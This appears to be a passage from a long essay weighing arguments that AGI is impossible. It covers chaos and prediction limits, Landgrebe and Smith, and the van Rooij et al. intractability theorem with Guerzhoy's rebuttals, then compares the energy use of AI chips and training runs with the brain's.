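### How far ahead anyone can predict

A compressed model leaves out detail, and in some systems small details become important. A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. If a forecast starts with an error δ, the error after time t is roughly δ × e^(λt), where λ is the rate of growth. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some tolerance Δ, and solving for the time gives the prediction horizon:

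T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

Suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every two days, which is realistic for large weather patterns. Then λ is 0.35 per day. If the initial error is a quarter of a degree and a forecast is worthless once it is 4 degrees out, the error can double four times, so the horizon is eight days. Instruments ten times as accurate would extend the horizon by less than a week. A 30-day forecast would need an initial error of about a ten-thousandth of a degree, and a one-year forecast would need one of about 5 × 10^-55 degrees.

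Real weather is harder to predict than this formula implies, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms and then spread to the storms. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that weather may be unpredictable beyond two or three weeks, even with better instruments.

The formula gives the "infinite" argument its best case. Each further stretch of time requires the same number of additional digits, so predicting a chaotic system forever would require infinitely many, which no finite machine could store. But a forecast for any fixed date needs only a finite number, and that number is small. Forecasting a year ahead requires each temperature to about 55 digits, which take less than 200 bits. A computer can easily store those digits, but nobody can measure a temperature that precisely, and a larger computer would not supply the missing digits.

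Chaos also limits prediction much sooner in some systems than in others. Simon (2024) notes in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* that NASA cannot predict the weather a month ahead, but has landed a spacecraft on an asteroid 200 million miles away and brought back samples. The planets also move chaotically, but errors in their predicted positions take about five million years to grow by a factor of e, so their positions can be predicted accurately for a mission of a few years.

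### Acting without exact forecasts

People rarely have to predict far ahead without looking again. Imagine balancing a one-metre stick on your palm, with a weight at the top. The stick falls faster the further it leans, with λ = √(9.8/1), or 3.1 per second. If the top starts one millimetre off balance and you can recover it from up to 20 centimetres, you have

T = ln(200)/3.1 ≈ 1.7 seconds

before you lose it. But if you look and correct every fifth of a second, the error less than doubles between corrections. You can keep the stick up for an hour although you never see more than two seconds ahead.

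Around 2000, control theorists proved that a controller can keep a simple unstable system of this kind steady only if it receives more than λ/ln 2 bits per second about the system's state, which is 4.5 bits per second for the stick. If you could measure the stick only once and then had to plan every movement for the next hour with your eyes closed, you would need its starting position to nearly 5,000 digits, far finer than anything physical. Feedback supplies the same information a few bits at a time, as it is needed, and the controller can forget each measurement after using it.

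A general intelligence therefore needs only limited foresight and a steady supply of evidence when it can observe and correct its mistakes. When it can't correct them, as when launching a probe that cannot steer or releasing a virus, it has to get it right the first time, and the prediction horizon limits a machine just as it limits a person.

### Laforte's perfect simulator

Laforte argues against superintelligence on the grounds that calculation can't supply all the evidence it would need. He gives the example of engineers searching for new materials, who calculate and simulate but then test, because a real material always has some property that the calculations left out. He argues that a superintelligence could skip testing only with a perfectly accurate simulation of everything, which would require infinite computing. In his view, a finite amount would not be enough, because the fact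 it needed might lie in the part of the calculation that it had left out.

That last step shows that a finite calculation cannot guarantee a perfect answer, but not that an infinite one could. If nobody has measured an impurity in the metal, no amount of computing will reveal it, just as no computer can supply the missing digits in a weather forecast. Laforte has found a limit on what can be known without observation, but he attributes it to the computer.

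A simulation can be useful without being perfect. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 candidate alloys would work. A laboratory that tests them in random order needs about 909 tests on average to find one. If a flawed simulation narrows the list to 100 candidates but misses two of the ten good ones, the laboratory needs only about 11. Laforte would call a machine that did this supercharged general intelligence, since people would still have to test its output. But the usual definitions of superintelligence require it to outperform people, and a machine can do that while still relying on laboratories. His argument rules out a machine that needs no laboratories, which few researchers predict.

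He is right about the tests themselves, and this deserves more attention than his conclusion about infinity. Some facts can be learned only through experiment or observation, which take time. If a drug takes four years of thought and six years of trials to develop, an infinitely fast thinker would still need the six years. Better thinking may reduce the number of trials or allow them to run in parallel, but it cannot speed up a patient's response to the drug. Anyone who forecasts that a superintelligence will solve every scientific problem within days of being switched on has to explain how it would get the data in that time.

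### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make a more careful argument from the same unpredictability. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they argued that AGI would need a program that implements a mathematical model of how people behave in dialogue, and that no such model can exist. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they extended this to the whole brain. A computer can run only what mathematics can model, they argued, and the brain is a complex system that mathematics cannot model well enough for a computer to run. Such a system is chaotic, draws energy from outside, has parts that change their roles, and has no stable set of possible states.

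They put most weight on the claim that such systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many cases doesn't show what happens to one case over time. *Why machines will still not rule the world* borrows an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies your money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average gain is 5 per cent per round, so after 100 rounds a large crowd of gamblers who each started with £100 would have about £13,000 on average. But a few winners would hold nearly all the money, and the typical gambler, who loses about 5 per cent per round, would end up with 52 pence.

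Non-ergodicity alone doesn't stop a computer from making useful predictions. A short program can work out that a gambler who stakes only a quarter of their money each round will typically end with about £186. Landgrebe and Smith accept that this example is too simple to represent real complex systems, where the odds are unknown and changing. They object that a machine-learning model trained on past data isn't guaranteed to work once the process behind the data has changed. That is correct, but it is also true of people, who lose money in new kinds of financial crisis and misjudge foreign customs.

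Landgrebe and Smith answer that brains cope with new situations without preparation, and that this is what intelligence is. Simon (2023), in *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)*, thinks the word "cope" is ambiguous. People don't cope with hurricanes and stock markets if coping means doing as well as somebody with accurate models of them. If it means muddling through with rough approximations, as people do, then a machine with rough approximations might cope as well. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that brains succeed by interacting with the world rather than modelling it, but machines can interact with it too. Governors used feedback to keep old steam engines at a steady speed, and digital controllers now do the same job in modern engines.

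William Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist at Smith's university, thinks Landgrebe and Smith demand perfection from a model of the brain. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he quotes their statement that for an AGI in natural environments "inexact predictions are insufficient", and asks whether people in those environments make exact ones. Human drivers are imperfect, so a self-driving car that caused fewer serious accidents than they do would be a success, even without a mathematical proof of safety.

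They deny the charge and say that no useful model of such a system is available at any level of exactness. By their own definition, a model is adequate if its errors don't matter for the purpose at hand. This makes their position more reasonable, but they must then show that every possible approximation is too poor for human-level work. They argue that the results of an approximation will "deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport reads this as a claim that the calculation would take too long, but it seems closer to a description of chaos. A simulated brain would soon pass the prediction horizon and stop doing what the original brain does.

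An AGI doesn't have to predict everything exactly. It only has to behave like some competent person. Two runs of a weather model with slightly different starting points disagree completely after a month, yet both still produce believable weather. Similarly, Simon notes that nobody can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land, but meteorologists can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. An exact copy of one person may well be impossible, which would be a problem for mind uploading but not for AGI. Landgrebe and Smith (2023), in *Why machines do not understand*, say that machines can at best imitate a mind partially, as a forecast imitates the weather. But imperfect forecasts are still useful enough for airlines to rely on them every day.

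Rapaport's other reply distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second and compare it to the halting problem, but they don't derive a contradiction, as the proof for the halting problem does. Their evidence is that existing methods fail and that eminent physicists, including Feynman and Heisenberg, doubted that mathematics would advance radically enough. Rapaport concludes that they have shown at most a practical limit of present techniques. He likens them to people who prove that no ladder reaches the Moon and forget about rockets. However, he doesn't offer a method that works, and the lack of an impossibility proof is not evidence that anyone will find one.

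Landgrebe and Smith's latest paper makes the testable prediction that machines will fail on word sequences absent from their training material. Taken literally, this is hard to defend. Even 10^15 words of training text could contain only a tiny fraction of the 10^40 sums of two 20-digit numbers, so a model that correctly adds randomly chosen pairs is handling sequences it has never seen. Landgrebe and Smith presumably mean a deeper kind of novelty, such as a situation that follows no pattern in the data, and they reasonably ask that this be tested with new material that developers cannot train on. They also concede that flawed benchmarks don't prove their thesis.

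Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone can obtain the equations that describe a complex system. They don't claim that the system would be uncomputable if its equations were known. Their opponents often cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes. Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training on a finite amount of data will find them. How much computing the search would take is a separate question, and some cognitive scientists claim to have proved that no realistic amount is enough.

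## Is learning human-level ability too hard for any computer?

A small, fast program can still be practically impossible to find. *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, by Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and four colleagues, relies on this difference between running a program and finding one. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities exists and may run quickly. They then claim to prove that no method of learning from examples, present or future, can find such a program with a realistic amount of time and data. If they are right, critics of AGI have the lower bound they need.

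In his taxonomy of doubts about language models, Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, treats the argument by van Rooij and colleagues as the prime example of a claim about learning. He credits them with stating it as mathematics, which allowed other people to check it. He classes the philosopher Jerry Fodor's doubts as a claim about how much computation thinking itself takes, because Fodor suspected that working out which beliefs each new event affects is intractable. Guerzhoy also lists two doubts that don't concern the amount of computation. Some people compare language models to programs that count short runs of words, which implies that the models cannot represent what human-level language requires. Others hold that producing language is not computation at all.

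### Polynomial and exponential cost

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how fast the cost of solving it grows with the size of the input, n. If the cost is n³ steps, it grows as a polynomial. If it is 2^n steps, it grows exponentially. On a machine that takes 10^18 steps per second, the two compare as follows:

| n | n³ steps | 2^n steps | Time for 2^n steps |
|---|---|---|---|
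| 10 | 1,000 | 1,024 | an instant |
| 50 | 125,000 | 1.1 × 10^15 | a thousandth of a second |
| 100 | 1 million | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |
| 400 | 64 million | 2.6 × 10^120 | far beyond the age of the universe |

Faster hardware barely helps when the number of steps a computation needs grows exponentially with the problem size, n. In the same amount of time, a machine a thousand times as fast can handle an n ten times as large if the computation takes n³ steps, but an n larger by only about ten if it takes 2^n steps.

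The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and the class NP contains those for which it can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. Suppose a host must choose among n guests under conditions such as "invite Ann or Bob, or leave out Carl". Checking a guest list against the conditions is quick, but there are 2^n possible lists, and nobody knows a method that always finds an acceptable one in polynomial time. This problem, called satisfiability or SAT, is NP-hard, which means that a polynomial-time method for solving it would yield one for every problem in NP.

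Most specialists believe that no such method exists, meaning that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it. The argument about learning needs a slightly stronger assumption, because learners draw random examples. It assumes that even computers that make random choices and tolerate a small risk of error cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Most specialists also believe this assumption, written NP ⊄ BPP.

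### What the learner has to do

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. They use "AGI" for a demanding version of human-level AI that can apply any belief to any new problem, but they require very little of Ingenia's program.

A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits. Out of the set B of all possible behaviours, people might display only those in a smaller set B_s when they are in situation s. A distribution D determines how often each pair of situation and behaviour occurs. The problem, AI-by-Learning, then has these parts:

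- The engineer receives a number K, the maximum size of the program, and can draw examples from D.
- The engineer must produce a program of size at most K, which runs an algorithm A.
- With probability at least δ(n), the algorithm must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the success rate of random guessing. Both δ and ε may shrink as n grows, but each must stay at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large. For example, if 4 of 16 possible behaviours are human-like, random guessing succeeds 25 per cent of the time. If n = 100, δ = 1/n and ε = 1/n², one attempt in a hundred has to yield a program that is right 25.01 per cent of the time.

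The examples contain no errors, the engineer may use any learning method, and a suitable program is guaranteed to exist. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that real engineers face a harder task, so if this easier task is intractable, building AGI from human data must be too.

### The proof

The proof links AI-by-Learning to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Each example in this puzzle is a string x of n bits with a single bit y attached. The solver knows that one of two things is true:

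- **Perfect:** some fast program of size at most k always predicts y correctly from x.
- **Chance:** no program of that size, however slow, is right with probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

If c is 1/2 and n is 10,000, the margin above one half is less than 10^-30. The solver must say which case holds. Van Rooij and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Shuichi Hirahara that the puzzle is intractable, even though the two cases are almost as far apart as they can be.

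Now suppose somebody had a polynomial-time method for AI-by-Learning. They could use it on the puzzle:

1. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k.
2. Run the learning method many times, and collect the programs it produces.
3. Test every program on fresh examples, and keep the most accurate.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program clearly beats a coin toss, and "chance" if it doesn't.

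In the perfect case, each run succeeds with probability at least δ. If δ is 1/100, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. In the chance case, no program of the permitted size can do better than chance by a margin that the test would detect. A million fresh examples are enough to distinguish 51 per cent accuracy from 50. The number of runs and tests grows only polynomially with n, so the procedure would solve an intractable puzzle in polynomial time. If NP ⊄ BPP, no such procedure can exist, so the learning method cannot exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem.

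### From the theorem to the wider conclusions

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that resembles a mind in careless tests. They extend this conclusion to single capacities such as language and reasoning, because those also deal with an unlimited range of situations. They argue that splitting the mind into easier parts would not help, because putting the parts back together would then have to be intractable.

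They also conclude that AGI is not inevitable, since without a practical way to carry out a search, nobody can promise that it will succeed. That is reasonable, and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, agrees that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. But uncertainty about whether AGI will be achieved doesn't show that it is impossible.

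Their conclusion that trained systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations is weaker than it sounds, because such a system could still be right in almost all situations. If each situation is described by 100 bits, there are about 10^30 of them, and a system that handled 99.9 per cent correctly would still be wrong in about 10^27.

Their advice to cognitive scientists doesn't depend on the theorem. They reject "makeism", the view that building a mind is enough to explain it. In a later article, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest point out that people used tables to predict the tides long before anybody could explain them. Psychologists might likewise learn nothing about how people think from a machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly. This is a good reason not to treat a language model as a theory of the mind, but it has no bearing on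 whether engineers can build AGI.

### Human behaviour or any behaviour?

Guerzhoy's main objection is that D changes meaning during the proof. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had printed the original paper, published the objection in 2026. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the reduction D is whatever distribution the puzzle supplies, provided that a fast program can generate examples from it. A learner might do well on human behaviour but fail on the puzzle, in which case the reduction would not work.

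Encryption shows that examples can be easy to generate but hard to learn from. Suppose a program scrambles each string x with a secret key and outputs one bit of the result as y. It can generate millions of examples per second, but if the encryption is good, nobody can learn to predict y from them. Most human behaviour is not like this. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, and people's sentences mostly follow the grammar of their language.

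Guerzhoy accepts that the proof works if AI-by-Learning means learning from every distribution that a fast program can sample, as the appendix to the original paper states it. In that case the theorem is about learning in general, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some easily computed functions cannot be learned from examples.

Guerzhoy supports the objection by changing the subject of the proof. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection used to test image recognition. The same reasoning would show that no computer can learn to label those photographs, yet computers have been learning to do so since 2012. A defender might answer that ImageNet is a fixed collection, while the theorem concerns how the resources needed grow with n. Guerzhoy's other example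 avoids this problem because it covers pictures of any size. Learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below the midpoint is easy, but the argument would imply that this is intractable too.

The theorem supposedly rules out beating chance by even a tiny margin, and this can also be tested against existing chatbots. A typed question of 1,000 characters takes up about 8,000 bits. Almost no random string of letters is a sensible reply to it, so guessing would almost never work. Chatbots give sensible replies to such questions far more often than that. Van Rooij and colleagues answer that rigorous tests show the chatbots' likeness to humans is superficial, and researchers have found many failures this way. But a system can fail many tests and still beat chance by a tiny margin.

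Guerzhoy also denies that the result is a lower bound on the difficulty of building AGI. Perfect data and a low standard make Ingenia's task easier than a real engineer's, but having to handle arbitrary distributions makes it harder. Without a proof that the first effect outweighs the second, nobody can say which task is harder overall.

### What a learner brings with it

Every learner favours some patterns over others before it has seen any data, and Guerzhoy argues that a repaired proof would have to take this inductive bias into account. A convolutional network, the design that first did well on ImageNet, applies the same small pattern detectors across a whole picture, which works because an edge or an eye looks much the same wherever it appears. Connecting every pixel of a 100-by-100 picture to 10,000 units takes 100 million weights, while a 5-by-5 detector reused across the picture needs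 25.

Guerzhoy does not consider it an error that the existing proof ignores bias. The theorem covers learners with every kind of bias, because each fails on some distribution. Bias matters once D is the particular distribution of human behaviour, since a learner can then have a bias that suits that distribution.

Van Rooij and colleagues assume that a suitable program exists, so in the extreme case there is a "learner" that ignores its examples and prints that program. It would solve AI-by-Learning for human behaviour almost instantly. Nobody knows how to write this learner, and finding it might take far too long, but the theorem covers only how learning time grows with n, not the time needed to find a good learner. A hardness proof therefore has to cover a range of possible distributions rather than one fixed distribution, such as all the languages and cultures that a newcomer might have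 to learn.

Someone might repair the proof by finding a part of human behaviour that is as hard to learn as a secret code. People can follow any algorithm if they have enough paper, so their behaviour includes the results of some very hard calculations. Guerzhoy replies that how hard these are to learn depends on which data the learner sees. Learning may be easy if the examples include the person's written steps or a program for the same calculation, but it may be impossible for uninteresting reasons if they leave out everything useful. For example, when a person encrypts messages with a secret pad of random numbers, neither a machine nor another person can predict the result without the pad.

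### Worst cases and typical cases

NP-hardness describes the worst case. If P ≠ NP, every polynomial method for a problem such as SAT fails on some inputs, but it may succeed on many others. Guerzhoy's example is the version of SAT in which every condition mentions only two guests. If the host must invite Ann or Bob, leaving out Ann forces an invitation to Bob, which may force another decision, and so on. Following these chains leads to a contradiction or an acceptable list in polynomial time, so these puzzles are tractable even though SAT in general is NP-hard.

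Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also NP-hard, yet in 2006 mathematicians found the provably shortest route through 85,900 points on a computer chip. The points had a structure that their methods could exploit. But structure doesn't always help. Modern encryption depends on problems that appear to be hard in nearly every case, and knowing only that human behaviour has structure isn't enough to conclude that it is easy to learn. Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not shown that learning human behaviour is tractable, only that van Rooij and colleagues have not shown it to be intractable.

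The theorem also gives no estimate of the number of steps needed at any particular input size. It rules out polynomial growth, but some step counts outgrow every polynomial and are still feasible for quite large inputs. For example, n^(log₂ n) is about 2 × 10^13 steps when n is 100, which would take the machine in the table a small fraction of a second. When n is 1,000, it is about 8 × 10^29 steps, which would take 25,000 years. A critic would need to know both the formula and how large n is for human life to predict that AGI is out of reach.

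Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language studies, reported a talk in which van Rooij said that learning is NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". Such assumptions are one way to give a learner the biases that Guerzhoy has in mind. In the later article, van Rooij and Guest leave out this qualification and write that the Sun will die out before machine learning creates AGI. The theorem cannot support that forecast because it contains no quantities of time or energy. They do allow that AI systems may imitate people on well-defined tasks. They also changed the preprint's claim that AI "cannot possibly" approximate human cognition across all domains, writing in the published version that it cannot "realistically" do so. They don't cite Guerzhoy or respond to his objection.

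### The argument from our own existence

Guerzhoy has also proposed a more general argument against claims of intractability. It starts from physicalism, the view that people are physical systems that arose through physical processes. Suppose that producing organisms with human-level language is intractable if P ≠ NP. The Earth has produced such organisms, so either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened here. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt that P ≠ NP, as a minority of specialists do, than to accept such an accident.

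The argument leaves out at least one other possibility, which is that a problem can be intractable in general while a particular case of it is solvable with a planet's resources over four billion years. Intractability concerns how fast the required resources grow as a problem gets larger, and the Earth produced one human species, not a series of ever more complex ones.

A defender of the Ingenia Theorem can also reply that evolution did not have to match examples of human behaviour, and that any creature it produced would have counted as a success. Making something can be much easier than reconstructing it from examples. A computer can choose a random encryption key in less than a millisecond, but someone who sees only the encrypted messages may need longer than the age of the universe to find it. So evolution could have produced human minds with a tractable amount of computation even if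 no machine could learn to imitate them from examples, and P ≠ NP could still be true.

This reply protects the theorem by narrowing the claim. Van Rooij and colleagues say in their abstract that "creating" systems with human-level cognition is intractable, but evolution created such systems. If the claim covers only learning from examples of human behaviour, engineers can instead let a machine learn by trial and error, as programs have done to reach superhuman strength at chess without seeing a human game. They can also copy parts of the brain's design, or give the machine tools and written rules.

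Culture is harder to set aside, because children do have to match behaviour that existed before them. A child born in Finland learns Finnish, and the same child would have learned Korean in Seoul. Children also learn by asking questions, trying things out and being corrected, which Ingenia's examples don't allow, and they start with biases from evolution. Languages may have become easy for children to learn because children had to learn them. Still, nearly everyone who survived early childhood learned a language within a few years. Luck could explain the origin of one species, but not billions of separate successes. Learning a human language is clearly not like breaking a secret code for a learner with the right biases and some interaction.

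### What a proof about AGI would need

An intractability proof that applied to AGI would have to do several things that the Ingenia Theorem doesn't:

1. **Define the task.** The proof needs a mathematical description of human-level performance, with a range of cases that grows with n. Guerzhoy doubts that cognitive science is advanced enough to supply one.
2. **Stay within it.** The reduction must turn hard puzzles into situations and behaviour that could really occur among people. It must also require competence, which is what AGI means, and not an exact imitation of human habits.
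3. **Allow for what engineers can use.** The result has to hold for learners with any bias that people could find and build in, and for machines that experiment, run simulations or read programs as well as study examples.
4. **Put a figure on the cost.** Growth faster than any polynomial is not enough. The cost at the size of real human tasks must exceed the energy, time or data that people could supply.
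5. **Leave room for children.** Whatever makes the task intractable for machines must not also make it intractable for a child with a brain that runs on 20 watts.

The fifth condition is probably the hardest to meet. A critic could meet it by showing that children depend on some inherited bias that nobody can discover or copy with reasonable effort. That would be a claim about how hard the search is, and settling it would require both a theorem and evidence about brains, genes and learning machines.

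## How far is today's AI from the physical limits on energy?

AI companies search for programs by training them, then run the resulting programs for customers. The electricity used for each can be measured and compared with the physical minimum, the brain's energy use and the output of power stations.

### The energy of one operation

The NVIDIA B300 is a chip for training and running AI models. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300*, a page of specifications, it performs up to 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers and draws up to 1,200 watts. At top speed, one operation therefore takes

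1,200 W / (4.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s) ≈ 2.7 × 10^-13 joules.

To compare this with the Landauer limit, we need to know how many bits an operation erases. Forethought assumes ten. An 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and outputs one, which loses eight bits, and Forethought adds two more for the intermediate steps. Erasing ten bits at room temperature releases at least 2.9 × 10^-20 joules, so the chip uses about nine million times the minimum. If an operation had to erase 100 bits, the ratio would be about 900,000. A reversible machine would have no fixed minimum per operation.

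Chips do more operations per joule on shorter numbers, and many AI models still work well when each number has only 4 bits, which allows 16 possible values. The B300 performs about 1.1 × 10^13 operations per joule at 4 bits and 1.9 × 10^12 at 16 bits. *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (Tom's Hardware) lists a higher speed and power for the B300, but its figures give nearly the same 4-bit efficiency. Shorter numbers also mean fewer bits to erase, which lowers the minimum energy per operation, so the chip uses roughly six to nine million times the Landauer limit in every format.

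Much of a chip's energy goes into moving data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 1.5 × 10^-13 joules and that reading one bit from a chip's external memory takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules. Fetching a single 16-bit number takes about as much energy as 500 operations, so a chip is efficient only if it uses each number many times before fetching the next.

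Takahashi and Hayashi ask anyone comparing energy efficiencies to state which energy they counted. The figures above cover only the chip. SemiAnalysis puts the total at 1,900 watts per chip with supporting equipment included, and a working chip rarely reaches its top speed. At that total power, a chip averaging 40 per cent of its top speed would use about four times as much energy per operation as calculated here.

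### Chips and brains

How a chip compares with a brain depends on how much computing the brain's abilities require. Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) summarises the estimates described earlier. The table shows how much power B300 chips would draw to supply that computing if they ran at top speed with 8-bit numbers. It covers both ends of Carlsmith's plausible range, his central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s and his rough upper limit of 10^21 FLOP/s.

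| FLOP/s needed to match a brain | Power for the chips | Compared with the brain's 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2.7 W | 7 times less |
| 10^15 | 270 W | 13 times more |
| 10^17 | 27 kW | 1,300 times more |
| 10^21 | 270 MW | 13 million times more |

So the chip may already be more efficient than the brain, or it may be millions of times worse. People who call the brain vastly more efficient than any computer are usually making a different comparison. *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, for instance, notes that the human brain uses less than a millionth of the power of the world's largest supercomputer. But a supercomputer may also do far more computing than a brain. The American machine Frontier performs about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s on 21 megawatts. At Carlsmith's central estimate, that equals the computing of 1,700 brains, so Frontier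 would use about 600 times as much power as a brain for the same amount of computing. Frontier also calculates with much higher numerical precision than AI needs.

The post *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* goes to the other extreme. It treats 10^14 FLOP/s as a very conservative upper bound, which would put the B300 roughly level with the brain. A reply accepts the underlying count of 10^14 signals per second but objects that the signals are sparse, meaning that few synapses are active at any moment, and that graphics chips handle neural circuits differently from brains. This is a serious objection, because a synapse stores its strength where the signal arrives, while a chip has to fetch it. If the chip fetched 8 bits from external memory for each signal, the fetching alone would take

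10^14 × 8 × (5 × 10^-12 J) = 4,000 joules per second,

or 4 kilowatts, 200 times the brain's power. Ordinary AI models avoid most of this cost by using each number for many calculations at once. Whether a machine with a brain's abilities could do the same depends on its design.

Even if AI is much less energy-efficient than the brain, that might not matter commercially. A commenter on *Why the technological singularity by AGI may never happen* argues that electricity for a machine 10,000 times less efficient than the brain would still cost less than the minimum wage in many countries. Such a machine would use 200 kilowatts, which costs $20 an hour at 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Ho and colleagues give for American industry in 2023. This is more than most minimum wages, so the comment is too optimistic, but $20 an hour is less than many companies pay an engineer. Electricity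 for a machine 1,000 times less efficient than the brain would cost $2 an hour.

### Training a model once

The company xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and 246 million H100-hours, where one H100-hour is an hour's work by one NVIDIA H100, an older chip than the B300. An H100 performs at most 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule, so at top speed the chips alone would have needed

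5 × 10^26 / (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 3.6 × 10^14 joules,

or about 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

At top speed, 246 million chip-hours would have produced 8.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Together, the estimates of chip-hours and computation imply that the chips ran at 57 per cent of top speed, which raises the energy to about 170 GWh. Epoch AI then multiplies by 2.03 for switches and other hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training draw less than their maximum power on average, which gives 310 GWh. If the chips had managed only 40 per cent of top speed, the same computation would have needed about 450 GWh. Epoch AI warns that its estimate of the computation relies on vague public statements by xAI.

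A one-gigawatt power station would take 13 days to produce the 310 GWh that the training run used, and the largest station in the United States, at about 7 gigawatts, would take less than two. The same energy would run 89,000 human brains from birth to the age of twenty. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing rate, this is because the training run performed about 800 times as many operations as a brain does in twenty years and used about 110 times as much energy on each. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^13 FLOP/s instead, nearly all of the difference comes from the number of operations, and better chips would hardly reduce it. At 10^17 FLOP/s, most of it comes from the energy the hardware uses per operation.

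This figure counts only the final training run. Companies also train models that they never release and try methods that fail. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide published by Epoch AI, reports that final training runs account for less than a quarter of research and development computing at each of three AI companies. If xAI is similar, all the research and development behind Grok 4 took more than 1.2 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 1,200 GWh.

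The power needed to train a leading model has roughly doubled every year, and Ostrovsky estimates that a single training run could require 10 gigawatts by the end of the decade. No American power station can supply that much, but companies could link data centres in several places by fibre-optic cable. The limit is how fast people can build, which is far below any physical limit.

### Answering queries

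A trained model can answer any number of questions, while an educated brain serves one person. The total energy per query is

E = (training energy) / (number of queries) + (energy to run one query).

Training Grok 4 would add 310 kilowatt-hours to each query if the model answered a million queries in its lifetime, but only 0.31 watt-hours if it answered a trillion. Copies of a model that do separate jobs also share its training energy. With 89,000 copies at work, each copy's share is no larger than the energy a person's brain uses in its first twenty years. Grok 4 is not an AGI, and its copies all have the same knowledge, so they are not equivalent to 89,000 graduates. But even when training takes a lot of energy, each copy's share can be small.

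Ritchie finds in *How much electricity does AI consume?* that estimates for a typical text query converge on about 0.3 watt-hours. Ostrovsky's figure for a 100-word message to a free chatbot is 0.6 watt-hours, which includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. A human brain uses 0.6 watt-hours in 108 seconds, so if a person takes longer than that to write the same answer, their brain alone uses more energy than the chatbot.

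Harder tasks use much more energy. The International Energy Agency (IEA) says in its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, that video generation, long chains of reasoning and agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text query. At a thousand times 0.3 watt-hours, a task would use as much energy as a human brain uses in 15 hours. That could be more or less than a person's brain would use on the same task, depending on how long the person would need and how often the machine gets it right.

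The IEA also reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold each year. According to Ho and colleagues, the efficiency of graphics chips doubles about every 2.7 years, a gain of less than 30 per cent a year. Most of the saving must therefore come from other sources, such as smaller models, better software and numbers stored in fewer bits.

Total consumption is still rising because people use AI more often and for harder tasks. Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, which would raise their share of the world's electricity from 1.5 per cent to about 3 per cent. These totals include ordinary computing such as email and film streaming, but the consumption of data centres devoted to AI grew by 50 per cent in 2025. The brains of eight billion people use about 1,400 TWh a year, nearly three times as much as all data centres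 used in 2025.

Ostrovsky extends the recent trend and projects that American AI data centres alone will use 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. The IEA's forecast for all the world's data centres equals an average of about 108 gigawatts, which implies much slower growth. The IEA cites shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips, which Ostrovsky's extrapolation doesn't account for. Either amount is large enough to strain electricity grids but small compared with the world's energy use.

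### How much better can chips get?

Ho and colleagues estimated the best efficiency that conventional chips could ever reach. They considered two main uses of energy, switching transistors and charging the wires between them, and added these up for one 4-bit operation:

E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the heat from switching one transistor, and N is the number of transistors that switch, each of which charges at least one wire. C is the capacitance per metre of wire (the charge it stores per volt), L is the average wire length, and V is the voltage.

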